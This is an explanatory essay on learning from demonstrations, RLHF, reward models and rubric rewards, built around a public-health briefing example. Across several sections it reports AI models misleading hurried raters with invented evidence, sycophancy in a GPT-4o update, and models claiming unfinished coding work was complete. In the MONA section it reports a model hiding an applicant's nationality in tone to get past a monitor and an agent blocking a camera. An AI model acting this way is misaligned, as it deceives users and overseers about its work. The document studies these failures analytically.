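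The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model to make the expert's answers as likely as possible. This works well if the expert's policy belongs to a small known class. But a policy class has to describe the expert's habits of wording and layout, which can be far more complicated than what makes a briefing acceptable. Joshi and colleagues therefore make an assumption only about the reward, and prove that maximising likelihood can then fail even when R contains just two rewards.

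For example, suppose any briefing is acceptable under a lenient reward, but only briefings with caveats are acceptable under a strict one. The strict reward is correct, so the expert always includes caveats. A policy could include caveats for every request in the training data and omit them for all other requests. The method doesn't rule this policy out, because the policy gives the expert's answers the highest possible likelihood and everything it writes is acceptable under the lenient reward. But all its briefings for new requests are unacceptable under the correct reward.

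We could instead allow only one policy for each reward, which chooses at random among all the answers the reward accepts, but this can fail too. Suppose there are 20 possible briefings, of which the true reward accepts 11 and a false reward accepts 10. They share only one accepted briefing, and the expert always writes that one. The false reward's policy writes it one time in 10 and the true reward's policy one time in 11, so the false reward has the higher likelihood. The resulting model writes an unacceptable briefing 90% of the time, however many examples it has.

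These failures depend on which policies the method can choose from. A real neural network that saw the same answer every time would probably repeat it and do well. The theorems show that high likelihood alone does not guarantee good answers to new requests, so any guarantee has to come from something else, such as the network's tendency to learn simple patterns.

Joshi and colleagues offer a different algorithm, which compares the candidate rewards directly:

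1. Give every reward in R a weight of 1.
2. For each request, choose the answer for which the rewards that accept it have the greatest total weight.
3. Look at the expert's answer, and set the weight of every reward that rejects it to zero.
4. Double the weight of every reward that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the algorithm's.

The algorithm gets no feedback on whether its own answers were acceptable, but it makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, where |R| is the number of candidate rewards. The total weight starts at |R| and never rises above it. Doubling adds the weight of the rewards that accept only the expert's answer, while setting weights to zero removes at least the weight of those that accept only the algorithm's answer. The weight removed is at least as large as the weight added because the algorithm chose the answer with the most support. The true reward always accepts the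 expert's answer, so its weight never falls, and it doubles whenever the algorithm makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is at least 2^M, which can't be more than |R|.

With a million candidate rewards, the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes over any number of requests. A simple majority vote among the rewards that agree with the expert so far can make almost half a million mistakes.

To write briefings for new requests, the developers run the algorithm once through m examples, save every intermediate version and pick one at random for each request. If the expert's answers are always acceptable, the regret is of order log|R|/m. With a million candidate rewards and the constants that Joshi and colleagues give, about 7,700 examples guarantee a regret of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. But if R contains every reward that a network with a billion 32-bit parameters can compute, the number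 rises to about ten trillion. The algorithm would also have to store a weight for every setting of the parameters, which is impossible. The result shows that the examples contain enough information, but the algorithm isn't yet a practical way to train large models.

It also shows that doing as well as an expert can be much easier than copying one. If every answer is acceptable, a model can succeed perfectly without any examples. But if there are also infinitely many possible requests, no number of examples would be enough for it to match how often the expert gives each answer.

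### What a second answer is worth

The regret falls more slowly if the expert sometimes gives bad answers. Suppose there are two possible briefings, only one of which is acceptable, and the expert writes the acceptable one 52% of the time. To come within one percentage point of the expert, an algorithm has to work out which one the expert writes more often. This takes on the order of 10,000 examples. In general, the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed gap between the algorithm's success rate and the expert's.

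Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that the number of examples needed grows only as 1/ε, rather than 1/ε², if the algorithm may return two or more answers and is judged by the best of them. In the example, it can return both briefings. Returning k answers also reduces the part of the requirement that depends on the number of candidate rewards, from log|R| to log|R|/log k, so sixteen answers need a quarter as many examples for this part as two do. This second reduction can disappear if one policy has to do as well as the expert under every reward in R at once, but the improvement to 1/ε remains.

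This is useful when someone can recognise the best answer, as with programs that have tests. But a second briefing doesn't solve the director's problem if she can't tell which of the two is better.

### Learning to choose an acceptable answer

Choosing from several answers is also a learning problem. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) determines exactly when an algorithm can solve it. The paper assumes that, for every request, the reference policy writes an acceptable response with probability at least γ. During training, the model writes a slate of k candidates for each request, and the developers learn which ones are acceptable under r*. The algorithm must then choose an acceptable candidate from the slate for a new request.

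The slate must be large enough to contain one. The chance that all k candidates are unacceptable is at most (1 − γ)^k, which is no more than e^(−γk), so it is enough that

k ≥ (1/γ) ln(1/ε)

If γ is 0.2 and ε is 0.05, the right-hand side is 14.98. With 15 candidates, the chance that none is acceptable is about 3.5%.

Whether the algorithm can learn to choose well depends on how varied the set R of candidate rewards is. Given d requests, each with a pair of possible responses, there are 2^d ways to pick one winner from each pair. R shatters the pairs if, for every choice of winners, it contains a reward that accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The alignment dimension of R is the largest number of pairs it can shatter, or infinity if there is no largest number.

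Suppose each request has a short briefing and a long one. If R contains only two rewards, one that accepts only short briefings and one that accepts only long ones, its alignment dimension is 1, and a single labelled pair is enough to identify the correct reward for every other request. If R contains a reward for every combination of preferences across infinitely many requests, its dimension is infinite, and labels for one request give no information about the next.

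Shattering d pairs takes at least 2^d different rewards, so a finite class R has a dimension of at most log₂|R|. A class of a million rewards therefore has a dimension of at most 19.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn to choose acceptable responses if and only if the alignment dimension is finite. To prove that a finite dimension is enough, they train a comparator, which predicts which response in a pair is acceptable when exactly one of them is. They train it on one random pair from each training slate, discarding pairs in which both responses have the same label. For a new request, the comparator picks a winner from every pair of candidates, and the algorithm returns the candidate with the most wins.

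Suppose the slate contains G acceptable candidates and B unacceptable ones, and the comparator is right about every pair with one of each. Each acceptable candidate then wins at least B comparisons. An unacceptable candidate can beat only the other B − 1 unacceptable ones, so it can't win the tournament.

The full proof divides the allowed error between the chance that the slate has no acceptable candidate and the chance that the comparator misjudges a mixed pair. This raises the slate size in the example from 15 candidates to 19. Those 19 form 171 pairs, so the comparator can misjudge a mixed pair in at most about one of every 6,800 random pairs. The number of training slates the proof requires grows roughly in proportion to k²d/ε, where d is the alignment dimension.

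If the dimension is infinite, the reward can always include unrelated preferences that don't show up in the training data. Suppose developers label 1,000 slates of 15 candidates each. If R shatters at least 900,000 pairs, then for any given algorithm there is a case in which half of the reference policy's responses are acceptable, but the algorithm has at least a 2 in 7 chance of failing on at least one-eighth of new requests.

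An algorithm can sometimes choose well without being able to learn the reward. Suppose a briefing with caveats is always acceptable, while one without them is acceptable for some requests and not others, with no pattern. The algorithm can't learn from any finite training set whether the version without caveats is acceptable for a new request. But it can choose the version with caveats whenever the slate contains one. If the slate contains only versions without caveats, they are almost certainly acceptable, because a large slate nearly always contains an acceptable response. The alignment dimension here is zero, and the task needs no training examples. An algorithm that first learned a reward from the labels and then chose the highest-scoring briefing could fail, because several rewards would fit the labels equally well.

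The theorem assumes that r* belongs to R, that every response is either acceptable or unacceptable, and that all the labels come from r*. Hanneke and colleagues leave graded quality and pairwise preferences for future work. For the briefing, the hardest assumption to meet is that the labels are correct.

### Labels that favour the wrong answer

Suppose graders compare a cautious briefing with a confident one and choose the cautious one 60% of the time. This could happen because the cautious briefing is better, or because the confident one is better but graders distrust it. The labels have the same distribution in both cases, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart, however many labels it has. If choosing the worse briefing causes the same loss in both cases, any policy incurs at least half that loss, on average, in one of them.

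Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, uses two such worlds to derive a limit on learning from biased feedback. Let α be the share of requests on which the feedback is biased, g the value lost by following the policy that suits the wrong world, and n the number of comparisons. Graders choose one of the two answers with probability ½ + b or ½ − b. The paper's bound is

worst-case regret ≥ (g/4)e^(−nακ), where κ = 4b × artanh(2b)

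This bound shrinks quickly as n grows. If α is 0.05 and b is 0.1, it falls from 25% of g with no comparisons to about 0.4% of g with 1,000. It therefore can't support the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

The proof also doesn't match the paper's definition of bias. It assumes that graders favour opposite answers in the two worlds, so the labels gradually reveal which world is real. But under the paper's definition, graders favour the better answer in one world and the worse answer in the other. Since the better answer differs between the worlds, graders favour the same answer in both, as in the example above. The stated bound is still true, but it is far too weak, because the regret doesn't shrink with more labels. Gaikwad also argues that developers could solve the problem with a tool that identifies requests with biased feedback. Under the paper's definition this fails, because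 extra labels on those requests wouldn't show which answer is better.

If graders instead slightly favor the better answer in both worlds, the proof works. But this is the familiar problem of noisy labels, which more data solves.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, give a firmer result. In each of K rounds, an algorithm receives one comparison from each of M sources, such as graders or reward models. Let ω be the most by which any source's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones, added up over all the rounds. In the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret is at least

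max{√(K/M), ω}

Adding sources reduces only √(K/M). Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and each source is off by five percentage points in every round, so ω is 500. Increasing the number of sources from one to 100 reduces √(K/M) from 100 to 10, but the bound stays at 500. If the bias stays the same in every round, ω grows in proportion to K, and the regret per round never approaches zero.

How an algorithm combines the sources still matters. Shi and colleagues present an algorithm that weights comparisons to limit the effect of the bias, and its regret is at most about √(K/M) + ω. They also construct a case in which pooling all the labels and treating them as unbiased leads to a regret of about the smaller of ω√K and K. With the numbers above, that is 10,000, so the algorithm does badly in practically every round.

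### Accurate reward models that lead to bad choices

Even with unbiased graders, a reward model can be very accurate on average and still lead to poor choices. Suppose a reward model scores briefings correctly on a scale from 0 to 1, except that it gives a perfect score to a worthless kind that makes up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs. Its average squared error is 0.0001, and it ranks about 99.98% of random pairs correctly. A test on 1,000 briefings would have a 90% chance of including no worthless ones.

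If the developers choose the highest-scoring of 10 briefings, they get a worthless one about 0.1% of the time, but this rises to 63% if they choose from 10,000. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise finds in experiments that a reward model's accuracy may not be enough to reveal potential overoptimisation.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* calculates how large this mismatch can be. Let ε²ᵣ be the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's responses, and let C be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of a better policy from the reference policy. C is large when the better policy often gives answers that the reference policy rarely gives. For any method of choosing a response, there is a case in which its regret compared with the better policy is at least ¼√(Cε²ᵣ). For example, if the better policy always writes a briefing that the reference policy writes once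 in 10,000 times, C is 10,000. With the squared error of 0.0001 above, the regret can be at least 0.25, because such briefings are too rare among the reference policy's responses for the average error to show much about how accurately the reward model scores them.

Best-of-n sampling can do worse than this, because its regret can grow in proportion to √(nε²ᵣ). The paper proposes an alternative that accepts each candidate with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds a threshold, so an extreme score doesn't guarantee that a briefing is chosen. This method's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, and generating more candidates doesn't weaken the guarantee. In tests on school mathematics problems, its accuracy did not show the decline that best-of-n's did.

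Developers have to choose the threshold's strength without knowing C or the error exactly, but a poor choice is less dangerous than a poor choice of n. The method still can't find good briefings that the reference policy almost never produces.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

Developers could avoid labels and infer the director's preferences from her behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function that explains someone's actions. It usually assumes that people act optimally, or nearly optimally with random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, and an algorithm that doesn't account for them can infer the wrong preferences. If the director always skips the section on the trials' weaknesses, she may not care about them, or she may care but be short of time.

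Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour π as the result of a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into actions:

π = p(R)

An algorithm that observes only a person's behaviour can't work out both their reward function and their planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, such as one that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. This is true even if the algorithm knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

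Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here, because several absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The director wants nothing and acts as she does regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and fails perfectly.

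A sensible explanation of a person's behavior has to describe both her goals and her particular biases, which takes more information. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives another explanation that is about as simple, in which she wants the opposite of what she really wants and pursues it in exactly the wrong way.

An AI that acted on the wrong explanation of a person's behaviour could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function compatible with that behaviour gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

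The simplicity argument is less rigorous than the rest because an explanation's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They argue that the result holds for any reasonable language, but nobody has precisely defined "reasonable".

Learning from people is still possible despite this ambiguity, but developers have to add assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences, which observation alone can't provide. People make such assumptions all the time and often agree about when someone is being irrational. Joshi and colleagues, for example, assume that the expert's answers are good, which lets their algorithm find acceptable answers without working out exactly what the expert wants. In the director's case, developers might reasonably assume that what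 she says about the briefing after reading it carefully reflects her preferences better than which sections she skipped. That assumption could also be wrong, but she can help them decide.

### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

A PAC guarantee limits how often a model fails, not which requests it fails on or how much harm each failure does. If the allowed failure rate, ε, is 0.05, a model can write 50 unacceptable briefings out of 1,000, and all 50 could concern the same disease.

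This makes distribution shift more dangerous. Suppose 1% of a model's training requests are about rare diseases, and the model fails on all of these and no others. Its error rate is 1%. If a new group of users asks about rare diseases 20% of the time, the model's error rate rises to 20% even though the model hasn't changed. More generally, if every kind of request becomes at most c times as common as in training, an error rate of ε can rise to at most cε. Someone deliberately looking for failures can repeat a request the model fails on, so no value of c gives a useful bound.

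Developers can reduce the shift by continuing to train a model on the requests it receives in use. But *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the AI Security Institute, points out that this only bounds the average regret, so individual errors remain possible. Guarantees for some forms of debate between AI systems also allow individual errors, since they ensure honesty in only a fraction 1 − ε of cases.

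Reducing ε until errors become negligible can take a lot of data. If failures are independent, a 95% chance of no unacceptable briefings among 1,000 requires an error rate of about 0.00005. An algorithm whose data requirement grows as 1/ε needs about 1,000 times as many examples to reach that rate as to reach 0.05. If the requirement grows as 1/ε², it needs about a million times as many.

The institute's agenda therefore includes ways to limit the damage from the remaining errors. A system could check possible actions before taking one, or have fewer powers when it might be wrong. It could also decline requests it is unsure about, but developers would then have no responses to grade on the requests where the system most needs to improve.

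## Can human approval serve as the objective?

The director can't say exactly what makes a briefing good, but she can read two and say which she prefers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on choices like hers, using human approval as a proxy objective. It has become a standard way to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant.

### From comparisons to a trained model

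Developers start by fine-tuning a language model on examples of good responses, which gives them the reference policy, π₀. The model writes pairs of responses to the same requests, and raters choose the better response in each pair. An algorithm then fits a reward model, r̂, using the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability of each choice. If y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ is the one the rater rejected, the algorithm minimises

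L(r̂) = −Σ ln σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻))

where the sum covers all the comparisons and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls when chosen responses score higher relative to rejected ones.

Suppose 100 health officials compare a cautious briefing on the fall-prevention programme with a confident one, and 70 choose the confident one. Let d be the confident briefing's reward minus the cautious one's. The loss is then −70 ln σ(d) − 30 ln σ(−d), which is smallest when σ(d) = 0.7, so d is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The loss depends only on d, so we can give the cautious briefing a reward of 0 and the confident one a reward of 0.85.

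Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy π to maximise

J(π) = E[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets how heavy it is. The policy that maximises J gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × e^(r̂(x, y)/β)

If the reference policy writes each of the two briefings half the time, the result depends on β as follows:

| β | Confident briefings after training | KL divergence (nats) |
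|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.69 |

In practice, the algorithm subtracts β ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) from each response's score. At β = 0.5, this lowers the confident briefing's score from 0.85 to 0.59. The cautious briefing is now rarer than it was under π₀, so the same formula raises its score from 0 to 0.59. The scores are now equal, so further training leaves the briefings' probabilities unchanged.

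When raters split 70–30 between two briefings, training with a light penalty makes the model write the majority's choice almost every time, even if the 30 officials who preferred caution were right.

RLHF was still an advance, because people can recognise many things they can't define. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. A formula for a good backflip would have to cover height, rotation, landing and whatever else makes the movement look right, whereas a rater only has to watch two short clips and pick the better one. The reward model trained on these comparisons then scores far more attempts than any person could watch.

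### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when raters are short of time. It distinguishes three rewards: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the automatic score that training uses in place of that person. It used two tasks with known answers so that all three could be compared.

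In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers, with three minutes for each. They also recruited 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. For the first task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the second, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

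The table shows how people's judgements changed after RLHF. The last column covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
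| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. After task-specific training, people judged the answers less accurately than chance. When the trained model argued for a wrong answer, it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

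These results don't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models for the question-answering task received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The code also cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

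They then repeated one of the three experiments with full passages, a newer model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, the reward hacking did not return, although accuracy was close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two experiments. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

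Wen and colleagues told critics that they deliberately limited the information because real evaluators can't check long documents either. Their paper didn't mention this, so the criticism of the headline claim stands. But the experiment still illustrates that training can make answers more convincing even when neither the writer nor the grader can tell which answer is correct. The director is in a similar position to the reward model if she reads a briefing without the studies behind it.

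### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback from users, rather than from paid raters, has led to misleading behaviour in real products. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

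OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the button signal from that of the other changes.

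Testing a model by what users like has much the same weakness as training it that way, because a model that has learned to please users can pass the test. Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

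OpenAI said in an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a person who clicks thumbs-up after reading encouraging advice hasn't yet acted on it.

### Rewarding the means instead of the end

Approval can mislead training even when raters understand the task perfectly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) point out that people often choose something for what it will lead to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. A reward model that doesn't account for this motive learns that vegetables are good in themselves.

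Their example has three states, and an agent that can stay or try to move on. We can picture an AI agent that works for the county month after month:

- While it waits for a funding round to open, it earns a reward of 0. There is a 1% chance each month that a round opens.
- While it prepares an application, it earns −1, because this takes up staff time.
- When the programme runs for a month, it earns 100. The agent then goes back to waiting.

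The best policy is to apply whenever possible and then run the programme. A full cycle takes 102 months on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 a month. Suppose the proxy gives preparation a reward of 5 instead of −1. Under the proxy, an agent that prepares the same application forever earns 5 a month, while one that completes the cycle earns about 1.03. Optimising the proxy therefore produces endless preparation and a true reward of −1 a month, the worst possible average.

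Ordinary reward learning can produce a much larger error than this. Suppose raters compare pairs of moves from the same starting state, and choose according to the future rewards they expect from the state that each move leads to. If we set the value of waiting at 0, preparing is worth about 97 and running the programme about 99, because preparation is only a step away from the reward. The probability that a rater prefers one move to another is then

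σ(V(s) − V(s′))

where V is the value of the state reached. The standard method assumes that this probability equals σ(r̂(s) − r̂(s′)). Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons linking all the states, the fitted reward r̂ equals V plus a constant. The agent then gets about 97 a month for preparing and less than 2 for completing the cycle.

The raters in this example correctly judge what is useful. The error comes from treating their judgement about the future as a reward that the agent can collect again every month. With longer sequences of actions, the reward model learns a mixture of reward and value, but even a small share of value causes the failure if the final reward is large and the wait is long.

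Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their small example. They expect similar trouble when an agent can reach the real goal only rarely but can stay at a useful step that earns no reward itself. A model that writes one briefing and stops has no such step to stay at, but an agent on a long research project can keep producing plans, literature searches and progress reports, all of which a sensible supervisor would approve of.

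### Work that looks finished

Some users report that recent models behave as though training had rewarded them for seeming to succeed. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that on large tasks that were hard to check, models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking". His account is based mostly on working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

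In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks concurrently. It wrote new versions of most functions but didn't make the program use them. The existing tests passed because they were still running the old code. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

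He found that using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but persuasive write-ups often misled it. On conceptual and writing tasks, where no program can check the result, the models barely seemed to try. His main explanation is that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded these habits, for instance by grading work that skipped a difficult part higher than work that attempted it and visibly failed.

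This is one researcher's experience, and he says he uses the models in unusual ways, often leaving them to work alone for long periods on very difficult problems. He can't always tell whether a failure comes from a bad incentive or a lack of ability, and he hasn't seen the models tell direct, obviously deliberate lies. His observations fit the theory that training rewarded apparent success, but they don't isolate the cause the way an experiment with different graders would.

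Anthropic's own assessments are more favourable. The company described Claude Mythos Preview, which followed Opus 4.6, as its best-aligned model so far on essentially every measure it had. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card, or testing report, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

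These results probably reflect real progress, and Greenblatt's examples come from models that Anthropic has since replaced several times. He predicted much of this improvement, giving a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, relative to what the models could then do. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist where experts disagree and checking an answer is almost as hard as producing it. A test of coding summaries provides little evidence about such cases, because someone can compare a summary with the code.

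The evidence on Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is also mixed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It also reports that the model says it suspects it is being tested more often than other recent Claude models do, which makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes a system card passage on biology research, in which the model still cited studies only loosely related to the problem and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. The cause could be poor judgement rather than a learned tendency to impress, but the director would have the same trouble spotting the problem either way.

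### Better-informed and later ratings

If hurried or uninformed raters are the problem, developers can choose better ones and give them more time and information. Wen and colleagues found that when they trained on actual correctness instead of the proxy, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. In the corrected experiment, giving the reward model the passage also coincided with a 23-point gain, though the newer model may account for part of it. For the briefing, developers could pay epidemiologists to read the trials before comparing drafts. This would catch a missing trial or an exaggerated result but wouldn't remove a bias the epidemiologists share.

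Developers could also ask for ratings after the consequences are known. A user who approved of encouraging advice on Monday might rate it differently a month later. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed a faster version, in which raters see a simulation of what the advice would lead to. These ratings are only as good as the simulation, and ten years of falls in one county are hard to simulate accurately.

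Ratings based on outcomes also give an agent a reason to manipulate the outcomes that raters see. Google DeepMind researchers tested a method that avoids this by keeping outcomes out of the ratings.

### Approving one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) distinguishes reward hacks that take a single action from those that take several coordinated actions. For example, an agent that writes its own grading checklist can write an easy one and then satisfy it. Neither action looks very bad alone, but together they earn a high score for poor work.

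Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach this because the checklist gets credit for the score that it later makes possible. MONA, which stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", removes that credit. In state s, it trains the agent to choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Actual later rewards don't count. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

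Looking only one step ahead also fixes the county example, where the fitted rewards were 97 for preparing and 99 for running the programme. An agent that adds up rewards over many months prefers to keep preparing and collecting 97, but an agent that compares only the immediate rewards runs the programme. Approval that includes the expected future is therefore useful for choosing the next step but unsuitable as a reward to add up over time.

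Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods:

| Setting | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes tests, then code to pass them | Wrote simple tests that poor code could pass | Scored lower in training but better on hidden tests |
| A model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on it | Hid the nationality in the tone of the rewrite | Did about as well as possible without using nationality |
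| An agent pushes a block into a hole, watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one block |

In the loan setting, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so a model could earn more reward by using nationality. A monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used that tone as a code for nationality when making its decision. Switching the nationalities and leaving everything else unchanged sharply reduced its performance but did not change the MONA model's.

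Another experiment based the approval on outcomes. A fixed copy of a model made a loan decision from each rewritten application, and the result of that decision became the approval score. The hidden code came back, even though the training was still short-sighted. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks like a good idea before seeing how it turns out.

An agent trained with MONA won't learn an excellent plan that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. A model that writes the whole briefing in one response can still win approval with a confident tone. MONA would help more with an agent that first chose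 which trials to include and later received a score for how well it had covered them.

### Rewarding honesty separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) leaves the flawed reward in place and adds a second one. After giving its answer, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed them and what it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores only the confession's honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating still keeps the reward it got that way. OpenAI's researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and collect a reward for doing so.

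OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong, then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement. Averaged over the tests, there was a 4.4% chance that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess.

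That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how honestly it confessed. If the model broke instructions in 40% of responses, it failed to confess about one violation in nine, but if it broke them in only 10%, it failed to confess almost half.

A second experiment is more informative about proxies. OpenAI used a weak judge model, which the model could fool, to score both the answers and the confessions. The answers scored higher with the weak judge but lower with a stronger one, while the confessions became more accurate. By the end of training, the model confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth about what happened is usually easier than inventing a coherent false account. In Greenblatt's experience, too, models that oversold their work typically admitted it when he asked.

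OpenAI describes this as a proof of concept, trained with relatively little compute and data, and it is unclear whether the model would stay honest under much heavier optimisation. Confessions also expose bad work without preventing it. Most of the missed violations happened when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. If the model skipped three trials to save effort, it could admit this to the director in a confession. But if she asked for a balanced briefing and the model wrongly believes it wrote one, it will honestly report that it followed her instructions.

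## Can success be broken into written criteria?

The instruction "Write a balanced briefing" leaves the model, and anyone who grades its work, to decide what balance requires. The director could instead list what the briefing should contain and have a judge model check each item. Rubric-based reinforcement learning turns the results of these checks into a reward. By 2026 this was a standard way to train models on tasks without a verifier.

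### From a checklist to a reward

A rubric for the briefing might have five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reports the results of at least three trials of fall-prevention programmes | 3 |
| Gives the programme's cost and the number of falls it should prevent | 3 |
| Mentions a limitation of the evidence | 2 |
| Makes a clear recommendation | 1 |
| Fits on two pages | 1 |

For each criterion, the judge model returns 1 if the briefing meets it and 0 if not. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

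r(x, y) = Σ wₖcₖ(x, y) / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and cₖ(x, y) is the judge's verdict on it. A briefing that meets everything except the criterion about limitations gets 8/10, or 0.8. A rubric can also list faults, such as invented sources, and give points for avoiding them. Training compares each response's reward with the average for all the responses, often 8 or 16, that the model wrote to the same request.

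Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and give one overall grade, for example from 1 to 10. This avoids having to choose numerical weights, but makes it harder to see why a response got its grade.

A weighted sum loses information. For instance, a briefing without trial results and one without costs both get 0.7. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a single underlying quality from the pattern of verdicts. The method scored 1.7 points higher than standard training across four test sets. It assumes that better responses are more likely to meet each criterion, which may not hold for the briefing, because a candid account of weak trials leaves less space for costs.

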